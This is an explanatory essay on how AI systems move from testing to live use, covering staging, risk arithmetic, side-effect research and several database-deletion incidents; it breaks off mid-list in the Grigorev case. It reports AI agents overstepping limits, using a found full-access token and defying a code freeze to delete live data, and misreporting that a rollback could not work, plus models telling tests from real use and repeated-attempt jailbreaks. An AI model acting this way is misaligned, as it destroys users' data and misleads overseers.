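# Development and production environments for AI systems: what changes when a system moves from testing to live use

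## What separates a development environment from a production environment?

A development environment is the set of computers, data and permissions that people use to build and test software. A production environment is the live setting, where the software serves real users and acts on real data and systems. Organisations commonly put at least one more environment between the two, usually a staging environment, which is a copy of the live setting used for final checks. Teams keep these environments separate so that programmers can make and fix mistakes during development without affecting users.

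Companies that build AI systems adopted this arrangement from ordinary software, but it fits AI systems less well. A language model's behavior depends heavily on the tools, data and permissions around it, and a company can use a new model on its own systems before anyone outside may use it. People often use "deployment" and "release" interchangeably, but this internal use makes it necessary to distinguish them. Deployment means putting a system to actual use, inside or outside the company that built it. Release means making it available to people outside the company, though laws draw that line in different places.

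### Development, staging and production

Cloud.gov, a US government hosting platform, describes the standard arrangement in its documentation page *Continuous Integration*. The page lists three core environments (development, staging and production), and a change moves from one to the next when its tests pass. NIST, the US standards agency, noted in its 2022 framework for secure software development that the names vary widely between organisations. It advised organisations to list their own environments, because they cannot secure them properly otherwise.

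Developers of GOV.UK, the British government's website, write code on their own machines. The site also has three hosted environments: integration, staging and production. *GOV.UK's environments (integration, staging, production)* (2025) describes each as a complete running copy of the site's software, with its own cloud account, network and settings. Product teams use integration to try things by hand and to run automated tests of the whole system. They use staging for checks that need conditions closer to production, such as running a major change on a full copy of the live data or testing the site under heavy traffic. Production is the live site that the public uses.

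Suppose a developer fixes the way one page displays a date. The developer tries the fix on a laptop, beside a copy of the relevant database, and then merges it into the main body of code. From there the sequence in *Deployments*, another page of the same documentation, takes over:

1. Automated checks run on the merged code, and a build service turns it into a package with a version number.
2. The deployment software installs that package in integration and runs smoke tests, which are quick checks that the main functions work at all.
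3. If the tests pass, the software installs the package in staging and runs smoke tests there.
4. If those pass too, it installs the package in production, runs the tests once more, and the public sees the corrected date.

If an application has automatic promotion switched on, nobody has to approve anything after the merge. GOV.UK allows this only for applications that meet written requirements. Developers can also install a version by hand, but it then goes only to the environment they choose. Internal rules forbid deployments after 5pm, or after 4pm on a Friday, and require a warning to the on-call channel before a risky deployment.

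The package stays the same from integration onwards, but the data it uses, the environment's settings and its users change.

### Why data and credentials stay apart

A test environment must be separate from live operation but also resemble it, and these requirements conflict. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems, includes both. The separation must be strong enough to keep test activity from affecting operations and live information from leaking into the tests. But test settings should also mirror live ones as far as practicable, since otherwise testers learn little about the system that people will use. The British government's *Working in pre-production environments* emphasises resemblance, requiring teams to test in a staging environment that replicates production as closely as possible.

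According to *Environment data sync* (2024), GOV.UK overwrites its staging environment with production data every night and its integration environment every Monday. Anything an editor saved in integration during the week disappears. Engineers call this a reset. It returns an environment to its starting state, so a team can work on real data without lasting effects.

Copying real data creates a privacy problem, which GOV.UK handles differently in integration and staging. Some applications strip sensitive data from the integration copy, and according to *Production and Integration*, the site's guidance for editors, content marked as access-limited never reaches integration. Staging gets the data unaltered because only people who already have access to production can use it.

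Each environment should also have its own logins, and its own keys and tokens, which programs use to prove what they are allowed to do. GOV.UK's editors need separate sign-in details for production and integration. NIST's December 2025 draft, *SSDF Version 1.2*, recommends dividing the network between environments so that an attacker who breaks into one cannot move on to another. Separate credentials also protect against mistakes, because a faulty script that has only a staging password cannot delete the live database.

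PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lacked that protection on 24 April 2026. An AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which draws on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, the agent then searched unrelated files, found a token with full access and deleted the production database with a single command. Hackread and Tom's Guide, in *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, both reported that the backups were also deleted. But Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes on the blog of the hosting company, Railway, that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data.

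There is less dispute about how the deletion happened. The token carried the broadest permission Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account, although Railway also had tokens limited to one project or environment. Anyone who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since removed this difference. The agent's task was in staging, but its token also gave access to production, and Railway's servers checked only the token.

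### Model, agent and deployed system

GOV.UK's date fix is the same thing in staging and in production, but with AI, what is tested is often only one part of what later runs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three nested levels. The model is the trained system that interprets inputs and selects actions. The agent is the model together with its memory and its harness (the software that gives it instructions, tools and permissions). The deployed system consists of the agents, the human operators and the organisation they work in.

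Each step outwards adds behaviour that a test further in cannot cover. A test of a model typically scores single answers, but an agent works in chains, where each output becomes the next input. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without an error only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Real errors are not independent. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, or the agent may catch it and recover, so the success rate for the whole task may be lower or higher than the rate for single steps implies.

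Testers never try every input, so they also rely on the range of possible behaviour being bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole. That range is hard to bound when an agent chooses which sources to consult and which tools to call, because the agent builds much of its own input as it runs. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, it is no longer quite the system the testers examined, even if nobody has updated it.

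Moving to production also changes the team around the system. Richard and colleagues point out that bringing in an agent alters who decides what and who knows what, which can make a team perform better or worse even if the technology stays the same. When agents hand work to other agents, work moves faster and failures have consequences sooner.

The PocketOS deletion involved all three levels. A test of Claude Opus 4.6 alone could have measured how readily the model uses a credential that nobody gave it, but it could not have revealed the token in PocketOS's files or the missing delay in Railway's interface.

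Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the record does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave, but that testing can still support narrower claims where the methods are mature. Their examples include a tightly bounded set of tasks, a measured spread of results from run to run, and limits that software enforces while the agent is working. One such limit is a token that works only in staging. If the agent had held only that token, with no other route to production, PocketOS could have known, without knowing anything about the model's judgement, that the agent could not delete the live database.

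### The stages of a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, usually passes through five stages. Companies differ in the details.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can usually touch |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers and automated training software | Training data, and practice tasks on isolated machines, often with code to run |
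| Evaluation in a sandbox | The company's testers, sometimes outside evaluators | Dummy files, simulated users and stand-in tools, with little or no internet access |
| Internal deployment | The company's staff | Company code, documents and computing clusters, as far as staff permissions allow |
| Limited outside access | Selected customers and testers | Those organisations' own data and systems, on terms the company can withdraw |
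| General release | Anyone who signs up | Whatever users connect it to |

A sandbox is an isolated computer environment that should stop a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. If a company releases a model with open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the difference between development and production grows because users run the model on their own machines and the company cannot recall it.

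The sequence is similar to GOV.UK's but looser. Evaluation happens repeatedly, and staff may be using an early version while training continues. A model in live use gains tools and permissions that it lacked in the sandbox. It may also gain production safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and permission checks that a company puts around a live model and may leave out of its tests. A sandbox result can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it will be in live use.

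Internal deployment has no good counterpart in GOV.UK's pipeline. Staff who try a new version of ordinary software before its public release are mostly checking it, whereas staff at an AI company use a new model for their work, which includes building and overseeing other models.

### What makes an environment "production" in substance

An environment's inputs, permissions and consequences are a better guide than its label to what a mistake in it can do. The inputs are real if they come from people or processes that will rely on the result. The permissions are real if they work on live systems. The consequences persist if they remain after the task ends, with no reset to clear them. An ordinary production environment meets all three conditions, but an environment can also meet only some of them.

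GOV.UK's staging environment holds real data, but a nightly overwrite erases any changes that tests make to it. Shadow deployment runs a new version on live inputs without letting its outputs take effect, so the version has real inputs but no real permissions. A public chatbot with no tools receives real inputs from a great many people but can change almost nothing directly, so its lasting effects come through what those people do afterwards. PocketOS's agent was given a task in staging but had production permissions.

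A model can be in production before it has any outside users. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an unreleased model to fix a fault in the company's live code. The engineer needs the answer, the model has permission to change the files, and the change stays once a colleague accepts it. This is production in every substantive respect, even if the company still describes the model as being in development. If the code is part of the software that trains or monitors models, a bad change can also affect the next model.

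People can also come to depend on the test environment of an ordinary website, and its owners then have to start treating it a little like a live one. GOV.UK's editors lack proper preview tools, so they use the integration environment to preview certain changes and to train colleagues. The site's engineers overwrite it weekly instead of nightly, partly so that trainees lose their work less often.

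### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces have long drawn a similar line between developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks, under controlled conditions, whether a system does what its designers specified. Operational testing checks whether it works in realistic conditions when operated by its intended users. A staging environment falls between the two, since it reproduces the machines and the data but not the users. The absence of users matters in command and control, where, as Richard and colleagues note, performance depends partly on how much operators rely on the system.

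Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, apply the division to frontier models. Their memorandum, written at Apollo Research for US defence and intelligence agencies, is mainly about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding this. They want agencies to run the full set of tests in controlled settings first and then repeat them in realistic ones. The realistic tests should begin with unclassified information, few permissions and low stakes, and gradually move to more sensitive conditions. If worrying behaviour appears, the model goes back to developmental testing for closer inspection. Before testing, agencies should also write down the results they expect, so they can compare the findings with them.

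The return path is the most useful part of this for AI, because it uses realistic trials to find new questions for the laboratory as well as to make a final check. It also suits the limits of the tests: Pistillo and Stix know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model will behave as intended, only ones that can find signs that it will not. For agents that keep a memory, Richard and colleagues argue that some of the evidence can only come from live use, which makes the decision to deploy a system "a continuing act". Where evidence cannot be obtained, they would set conditions under which the approval expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

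## Why do the stakes rise when a system goes live?

A model can do far more harm in live use than in testing, even if nobody changes the model itself. A simple formula separates the reasons:

*expected harm = failure rate × number of uses × harm per failure*

Suppose a shop's AI assistant quotes the wrong refund once in 10,000 conversations, and each mistake costs the shop £20. The expected cost is £2 for a trial of 1,000 conversations and £2,000 for a million live ones.

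When a system goes live, more people use it, so it has more chances to fail. The failure rate may also go up because live inputs vary more than test inputs and some users try to cause failures. Each failure can do more damage once the system has wider permissions and other people and software depend on it.

The formula calculates an average, so it suits frequent small losses better than rare disasters. If a single failure could cause irreversible harm, the chance of at least one failure matters more than the average.

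### The number of uses

Jones, Tong and colleagues write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while live models process billions a day. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day, but a test of 1,000 messages would miss it 99.9% of the time.

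The number of uses also keeps growing after release. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 and 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users also sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The number of failures can therefore grow even if the failure rate stays the same.

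For dangers where one failure is too many, Jones and colleagues calculate what they call aggregate risk. Each query has its own elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the probabilities for *n* queries are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

If each query to a model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for making chlorine gas, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 0.1% over 1,000 queries, about 63% over a million, and more than 99% over five million.

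The probability of failure varies widely between queries, and Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to fail. An average failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every query fails once in 100,000 attempts, or that one query in 50,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail. Ordinary users would see about as many failures either way, but in the second case anyone who finds a bad query can make the model fail within a few tries. Jones and colleagues use the pattern in these high probabilities to forecast failures in live use from small test sets.

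### What a clean test result can rule out

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the rate at which that result would have only a 5% chance:

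1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. Taking logarithms, *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which drug researchers use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. The figure 3/*n* is a 95% upper limit because, if the true rate were any higher, *n* clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

After 100,000 clean tests, the true failure rate may still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At 10 million uses a day, that is up to 300 failures a day. Lower rates are even easier to miss:

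| True failure rate | Chance that 100,000 tests find nothing | Expected failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

The upper limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, warns that when companies use the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect, they can make it look more common than it is. To lower the limit to one failure a day for a system used 10 million times a day, a developer would need 30 million tests without a failure, as many uses as the system would get in three days.

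The calculation also depends on the tests being independent. A developer can reach 100,000 tests with little effort by writing 1,000 scenarios and rewording each one 100 times. If all the wordings of a scenario pass or fail together, the developer effectively has only 1,000 tests. The upper limit is then 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures a day.

Test inputs must also come from the same mix as live inputs. Jones and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, to isolate the effect of scale. They note that data from a beta test, in which a limited group tries the system early, can partly reduce the difference between test and live inputs but cannot account for later changes. They had a model write their own misuse queries from instructions about particular dangerous substances, so a test with no failures would be evidence of a low failure rate only for similar queries.

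Even with identical inputs, test results carry over to live use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model fails only when it takes the setting to be real, the absence of failures in an obvious test puts no upper limit on how often it will fail in live use.

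The value of a clean result also depends on how reliably the testers recognise failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who find no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If a grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 100,000 apparently clean tests doubles to 6 in 100,000.

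### The variety of inputs

Language is one of the clearest differences between test and live inputs. Developers often look for faults by red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) says that most of this testing covers only English. But OpenAI reported that by June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used another language, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

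Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 English messages and once in 1,000 messages in other languages. If half of its live messages are in other languages, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 2,000. Testing only in English would give a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is about 50 times too low.

The mix of tasks also changes over time. OpenAI sorted ChatGPT messages into 53 kinds of task and found that users had tried twice as many kinds after six months as they had around sign-up. A test set based on what new users ask would miss much of what they do later.

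The system itself causes some of this change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that people may adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs and find uses its developers never intended. The resulting inputs do not exist until people have used the system, so developers cannot collect them beforehand. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep checking systems for as long as the systems are in use.

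### Users who try to cause failures

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Current models are much harder to provoke, but their average failure rate still gives little idea of an attacker's chances. Ordinary users send whatever queries come up, whereas an attacker looks for the ones most likely to make the model fail.

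Attackers can also repeat a query until it works. Jones and colleagues found that many queries that a model usually refuses still have a small chance, often below 1%, of producing the forbidden answer. If the chance is 1% and each attempt is independent, a tester who sends the query once will probably record a refusal, but an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. After 300 attempts, the chance is 95%.

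Security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools to help with cyberattacks (Bengio et al.).

Red teaming is meant to find these weaknesses first, but Majumdar and colleagues argue that it focuses too much on the model and neglects the product around it. They also note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. A model that withstands an elaborate attack in a laboratory may still be part of a product with a much simpler weakness, such as a password in a file that the model can read.

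### Wider permissions

If a chatbot with no tools wrongly recommends deleting a database, somebody still has to act on the advice. An agent with the right credentials can delete it directly. The model's judgement may be equally poor in both cases, but each failure can do far more harm when the model is able to act.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on Lemkin's social media posts, the agent deleted a live company database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system, but the agent evidently still could.

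In the PocketOS deletion nine months later, the agent likewise had far more access than its task required. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, argues that broad access is riskier when an agent has it than when a person does. An agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift, while a person typing a command knows the reason for it. An agent may also not recognize that a business depends on the data it is about to delete, and after a mistake it tends to keep going when a person would stop and ask for help.

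Railway had an interest in stressing the agent's role, since its own interface carried out the deletion immediately. But Abdelwahab also accepts that Railway had made the broadest token the easiest to create, a part of the problem that has little to do with AI.

### People and software that depend on the outputs

The PocketOS deletion also harmed businesses that had no part in using the agent. Car rental companies use PocketOS's software for reservations, payments and tracking their vehicles. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of these customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). If the same command had deleted a test database that nobody relied on, an engineer would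 have lost some time.

An organization can come to depend more on a system even if the system does not change. A company might start by having staff read an AI-written summary, then let another program act on the summary automatically, and later no longer employ anyone who can do the work by hand. The model's failure rate could stay constant, but each failure would do more harm. An outage would also do harm, and tests of a model's answers do not cover outages.

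A backup provider helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at the same time on 3 September 2026, which is unusual even though individual outages are common. The Slovenian magazine Monitor also counted Google's Gemini among the affected services. The timeline in its article *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) shows Claude in trouble from 15:23 to 18:16 local time and ChatGPT from 16:43 to 18:55. For about an hour and a half, a business that used one as a backup for the other could rely on neither.

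Monitor also remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. Most users could evidently wait a few hours in September 2026, but a short outage is only a mild test of how much they depend on the system. Wrong answers that look right could do more damage than an outage, because people and programs would keep relying on them.

### Can live use be safer than testing?

Tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Testers who run a model without its production safeguards count every bad output as a failure. In live use, a filter may block that output, or the user may notice the mistake and ignore it. To account for this, the formula can multiply the failure rate by the share of failures that get through. If filters stop 90% of failures and users catch half of the rest, the 300 daily failures in the earlier example fall to 15.

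Companies have relied on this reasoning for very serious risks. In 2025, several could not rule out through testing that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Human review can work in a similar way for agents. Abdelwahab explains that when Railway's own agent proposes a destructive change, the user reviews it before it takes effect. A proposal to delete the wrong database would count as a failure in a test of the model alone, but here a reviewer can reject it before any data is lost. Live systems may also be better able to recover than a test would suggest. Railway, which recovered PocketOS's data, keeps off-site disaster backups even for customers who haven't set up any.

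It is hard to know how much these protections catch. A company can measure the effect of its filters by comparing behaviour with and without them, as OpenAI has done. Users are a less reliable safeguard. Someone trying to misuse a model wants the harmful answer and has no reason to report it, and well-meaning users may trust the system too much to check its work. Vadlamani and colleagues say there are no good benchmarks for how people interpret and act on a system's outputs. A safeguard also works only if it covers the route the system takes. The PocketOS agent reached the database by a route that bypassed both Railway's review step and its undo period.

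Safeguards also have to make up for the increase in use. If a company moves from a trial with 100,000 uses a day and no safeguards to a general release with 10 million, the safeguards must stop 99% of failures to keep the number of failures per day the same. A live system can therefore be much safer per use than the model without safeguards and still do more harm in total than the trial did.

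## Why does it matter for evaluation that consequences persist?

Most tests of AI agents give the agent a clean copy of the environment for each task and score the result. Live systems aren't reset between tasks, so whatever an agent does in one task becomes part of the starting point for the next. A mistake can spoil later work or destroy something irreplaceable, and a score averaged over separate tasks doesn't measure that harm.

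### What a reset does to a score

Suppose an agent destroys the data it is working on in 1% of tasks and otherwise does everything correctly. In a test with resets, each loss costs it one task, so it scores 99%. In live use it works on the same data every time. If the risk is 1% in each task, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one loss in 100 tasks is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

For the same agent, the test score is the share of tasks that go well, while the 63% is the chance that the owner loses the data.

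If the loss is permanent and every later task needs the data, the agent can't complete any more tasks. The last column of the table gives the average number of tasks, out of 100, that it would complete before the loss.

| Share of tasks in which the agent destroys data | Score with resets | Chance of a loss within 100 live tasks | Average live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 1% | 99.5 |
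| 0.1% | 99.9% | 10% | 95 |
| 1% | 99% | 63% | 63 |
| 5% | 95% | 99.4% | 19 |

If the owner can restore the data within a minute, live results come close to the test score again. A test with resets is therefore a fair guide to work whose failures people can easily undo, such as drafting text that somebody will read before using it.

Even the 99% score depends on the grader detecting the loss. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that benchmarks often count a run as successful if the agent completes the request, even if it also makes other changes. If the agent in the example finished its task every time but sometimes also deleted the data, such a grader would give it 100%.

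Testers use resets so that every model faces the same starting conditions and one bad run doesn't ruin the rest of the test. Training usually depends on resets too. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, each attempt normally begins from a fresh starting state. But a reset can be incomplete, as in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where state persisted between supposedly separate runs.

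### Running the same tests without resets

The 63% figure assumes that the risk stays the same from task to task, which may not be true of real agents. *No Reset* (2026), a study from Meta, ran the tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of assistant tasks and one of software engineering, one after another in a shared environment, without changing the tasks or graders. Accuracy fell by different amounts for different models, and every model changed how it spread its effort, even where average accuracy held steady.

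The agents reused scripts and knowledge from earlier tasks, which shortened their work, but they also kept relying on assumptions they hadn't checked. An agent that learns how a system works could become less likely to damage it, or could carry the same wrong assumption into every later task. Training the models in persistent sessions narrowed the gap between the two kinds of score, so part of the problem may come from training that always starts fresh.

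*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data analyses and reset the code environment once, partway through. The reset helped on tasks where agents had been doing badly and hurt where they had been doing well. Some of this pattern could be chance, because a task that lands in the bottom group after an unlucky run will tend to go better on any second attempt. But the reset could also plausibly have caused it by discarding both the errors and the progress that had accumulated. Agents also took fewer steps and did less checking as the tasks went on, which may have made early errors harder to catch.

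### Side effects and safe exploration

Researchers worried about lasting damage long before companies gave language models access to databases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem of negative side effects with a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward does not depend on the vase. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance.

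One remedy would be to penalise any change to the environment, but a robot with that penalty would also resist changes made by people. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be unsafe, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The size of a change also depends on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan can be described as constant or as always changing.

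Amodei and colleagues also suggested penalising an agent for being able to cause side effects easily, even if it never does. A cleaning robot would then leave its bucket of water outside a room full of electronics. An agent that holds a token with full access to a live database poses a similar hazard, even if it never uses the token. This kind of potential is hard to measure. Empowerment, a well-known measure of influence, counts in bits how much control an agent's choices give it over the future. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit because it has two settings, despite the harm it could do.

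Learning by trial and error is also risky, because a system must try actions without knowing their results. A bad choice may crash a robot helicopter, not just lose points as it would in a video game. The paper's proposals for safe exploration include letting a system act freely only where someone can recover from its worst mistake. For example, a quadcopter can experiment high above the ground because there is time to rescue it.

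Sandboxes and staging environments apply this idea to software. They fail if the people who set them up are wrong about where the safe area ends, as PocketOS was.

### Learning to undo

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, tried to have a system learn for itself where the safe area ends. They trained two policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The forward policy tries to do the task, and the reset policy tries to return the environment to its starting state. In the simplest version the method works like this:

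1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy estimates the chance of getting back to the start after that action.
3. If the chance is too low, the software blocks the action and the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person or the simulator resets the environment.

In a small grid world, a stricter threshold in the third step cut outside resets by 78% without adding steps to the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many outside resets. A simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many outside resets and ended with a higher reward.

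The reset policy has to learn what it can undo, so early in training it may approve an action that turns out to be irreversible. This is tolerable in a simulator but could do serious damage in a live system. The goal of returning everything to its starting state also suits practice better than live work. A customer who books a car wants the booking to stay, and an agent that pursued this goal would cancel it.

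### Measuring lost options

An agent that works on live systems needs to make some changes and avoid others. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed charging it for the options that its actions remove. Their measure starts from reachability, *R(x; y)*, which is how easily the best possible policy could get from state *x* to state *y*. If the route takes a certain number of steps *N*, then

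*R(x; y) = γᴺ*

where γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. Reachability is 1 if the system is already in state *y*, and 0 if it can never get there.

The next step is to compare the current state *sₜ* with a baseline *s′ₜ*, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set *S* of all possible states:

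*d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)*

Taking the maximum with zero prevents a newly opened option from cancelling out a lost one. The designer multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the task reward. With a suitable weight, the agent will take a slightly longer path to avoid breaking a vase but will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the task requires it.

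Suppose an agent deletes a database, each step is one hour and γ is 0.99. If no copy exists, the reachability of the state with the data intact drops from 1 to 0. If restoring a copy takes 24 hours, it drops only to 0.99²⁴, or about 0.79. The measure distinguishes a permanent loss from a day's outage. It also gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for both.

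The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. In one experiment, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have made the starting state unreachable. An agent with the same incentive in a live shop might try to stop customers from placing orders.

Comparing an agent's effects with what would have happened if it had never acted avoids this problem but can create another. An agent that earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell from the end then put the vase back and let it break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues got better results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, and by projecting both outcomes forward to catch delayed damage.

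Calculating the measure exactly requires the reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical beyond small grid worlds. A database with a million yes-or-no entries has 2 to the power of a million possible states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment for side effects, still called for further research before anyone used the measure in large, changing environments.

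The basic formula also gives every state equal weight, so it does not distinguish a company's customer records from an arrangement of desktop icons. The baseline, in which the agent does nothing, can itself be harmful. If a car will crash unless the agent keeps steering, the baseline includes the crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### When retraining can keep up

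*Low stakes alignment*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a setting in which lasting harm is much less of a worry. It calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. Only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts, and that period is much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may do badly for a while when conditions change, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

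The formal version uses three quantities. The first, *ρ*, is the most that a single decision can change the value of the outcome, assuming that the system behaves well from then on. The delay *k* is the number of decisions before training can take account of the latest results, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, to the order of

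*ρk√T*

Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. A system that makes 100 times as many decisions has only about 10 times the total shortfall.

The bound is useful only if *ρk* is small compared with everything at stake. If an agent can delete the only copy of a database, *ρ* is at least the value of the data. A fast agent also makes *k* large, because it can take thousands of actions before anyone checks the results. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and retraining the model afterwards could not have restored the database.

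Even with low stakes, the argument has gaps. The mathematical guarantee applies to a class of smooth, bowl-shaped training problems that does not include neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. Many small decisions can also add up to a disaster if people cannot understand what the system is doing, because retraining corrects only the mistakes that somebody recognises.

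Testers can use the low-stakes condition to check a deployment as well as a model. They can ask how much one action could destroy, and how many more actions the agent could take before someone noticed and stopped it. Three companies learned this about their own deployments by accident.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database while helping to build an application for SaaStr, his community for people who run software businesses. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, nobody there had realised that the development version and the live application shared one database. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the database, although Lemkin had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes during the code freeze.

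The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

Replit announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change code. It also gave the agent access to the company's documentation. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, while the published application uses the production one. Replit's *Data recovery* states that owners can also restore the production database to an earlier point. The code freeze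 was harder to fix, and when Lemkin tried to impose another one on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 he was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) gives the full sequence. He managed his infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a state file. The agent advised keeping the new site's setup separate from that of the course platform. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Then the trouble began:

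1. Grigorev had left the state file on an old computer. Terraform therefore found no existing resources listed and started to create everything again.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform.
4. The agent proposed deleting the remaining duplicates with a single command, *terraform destroy*. Grigorev thought this was reasonable and let it run.

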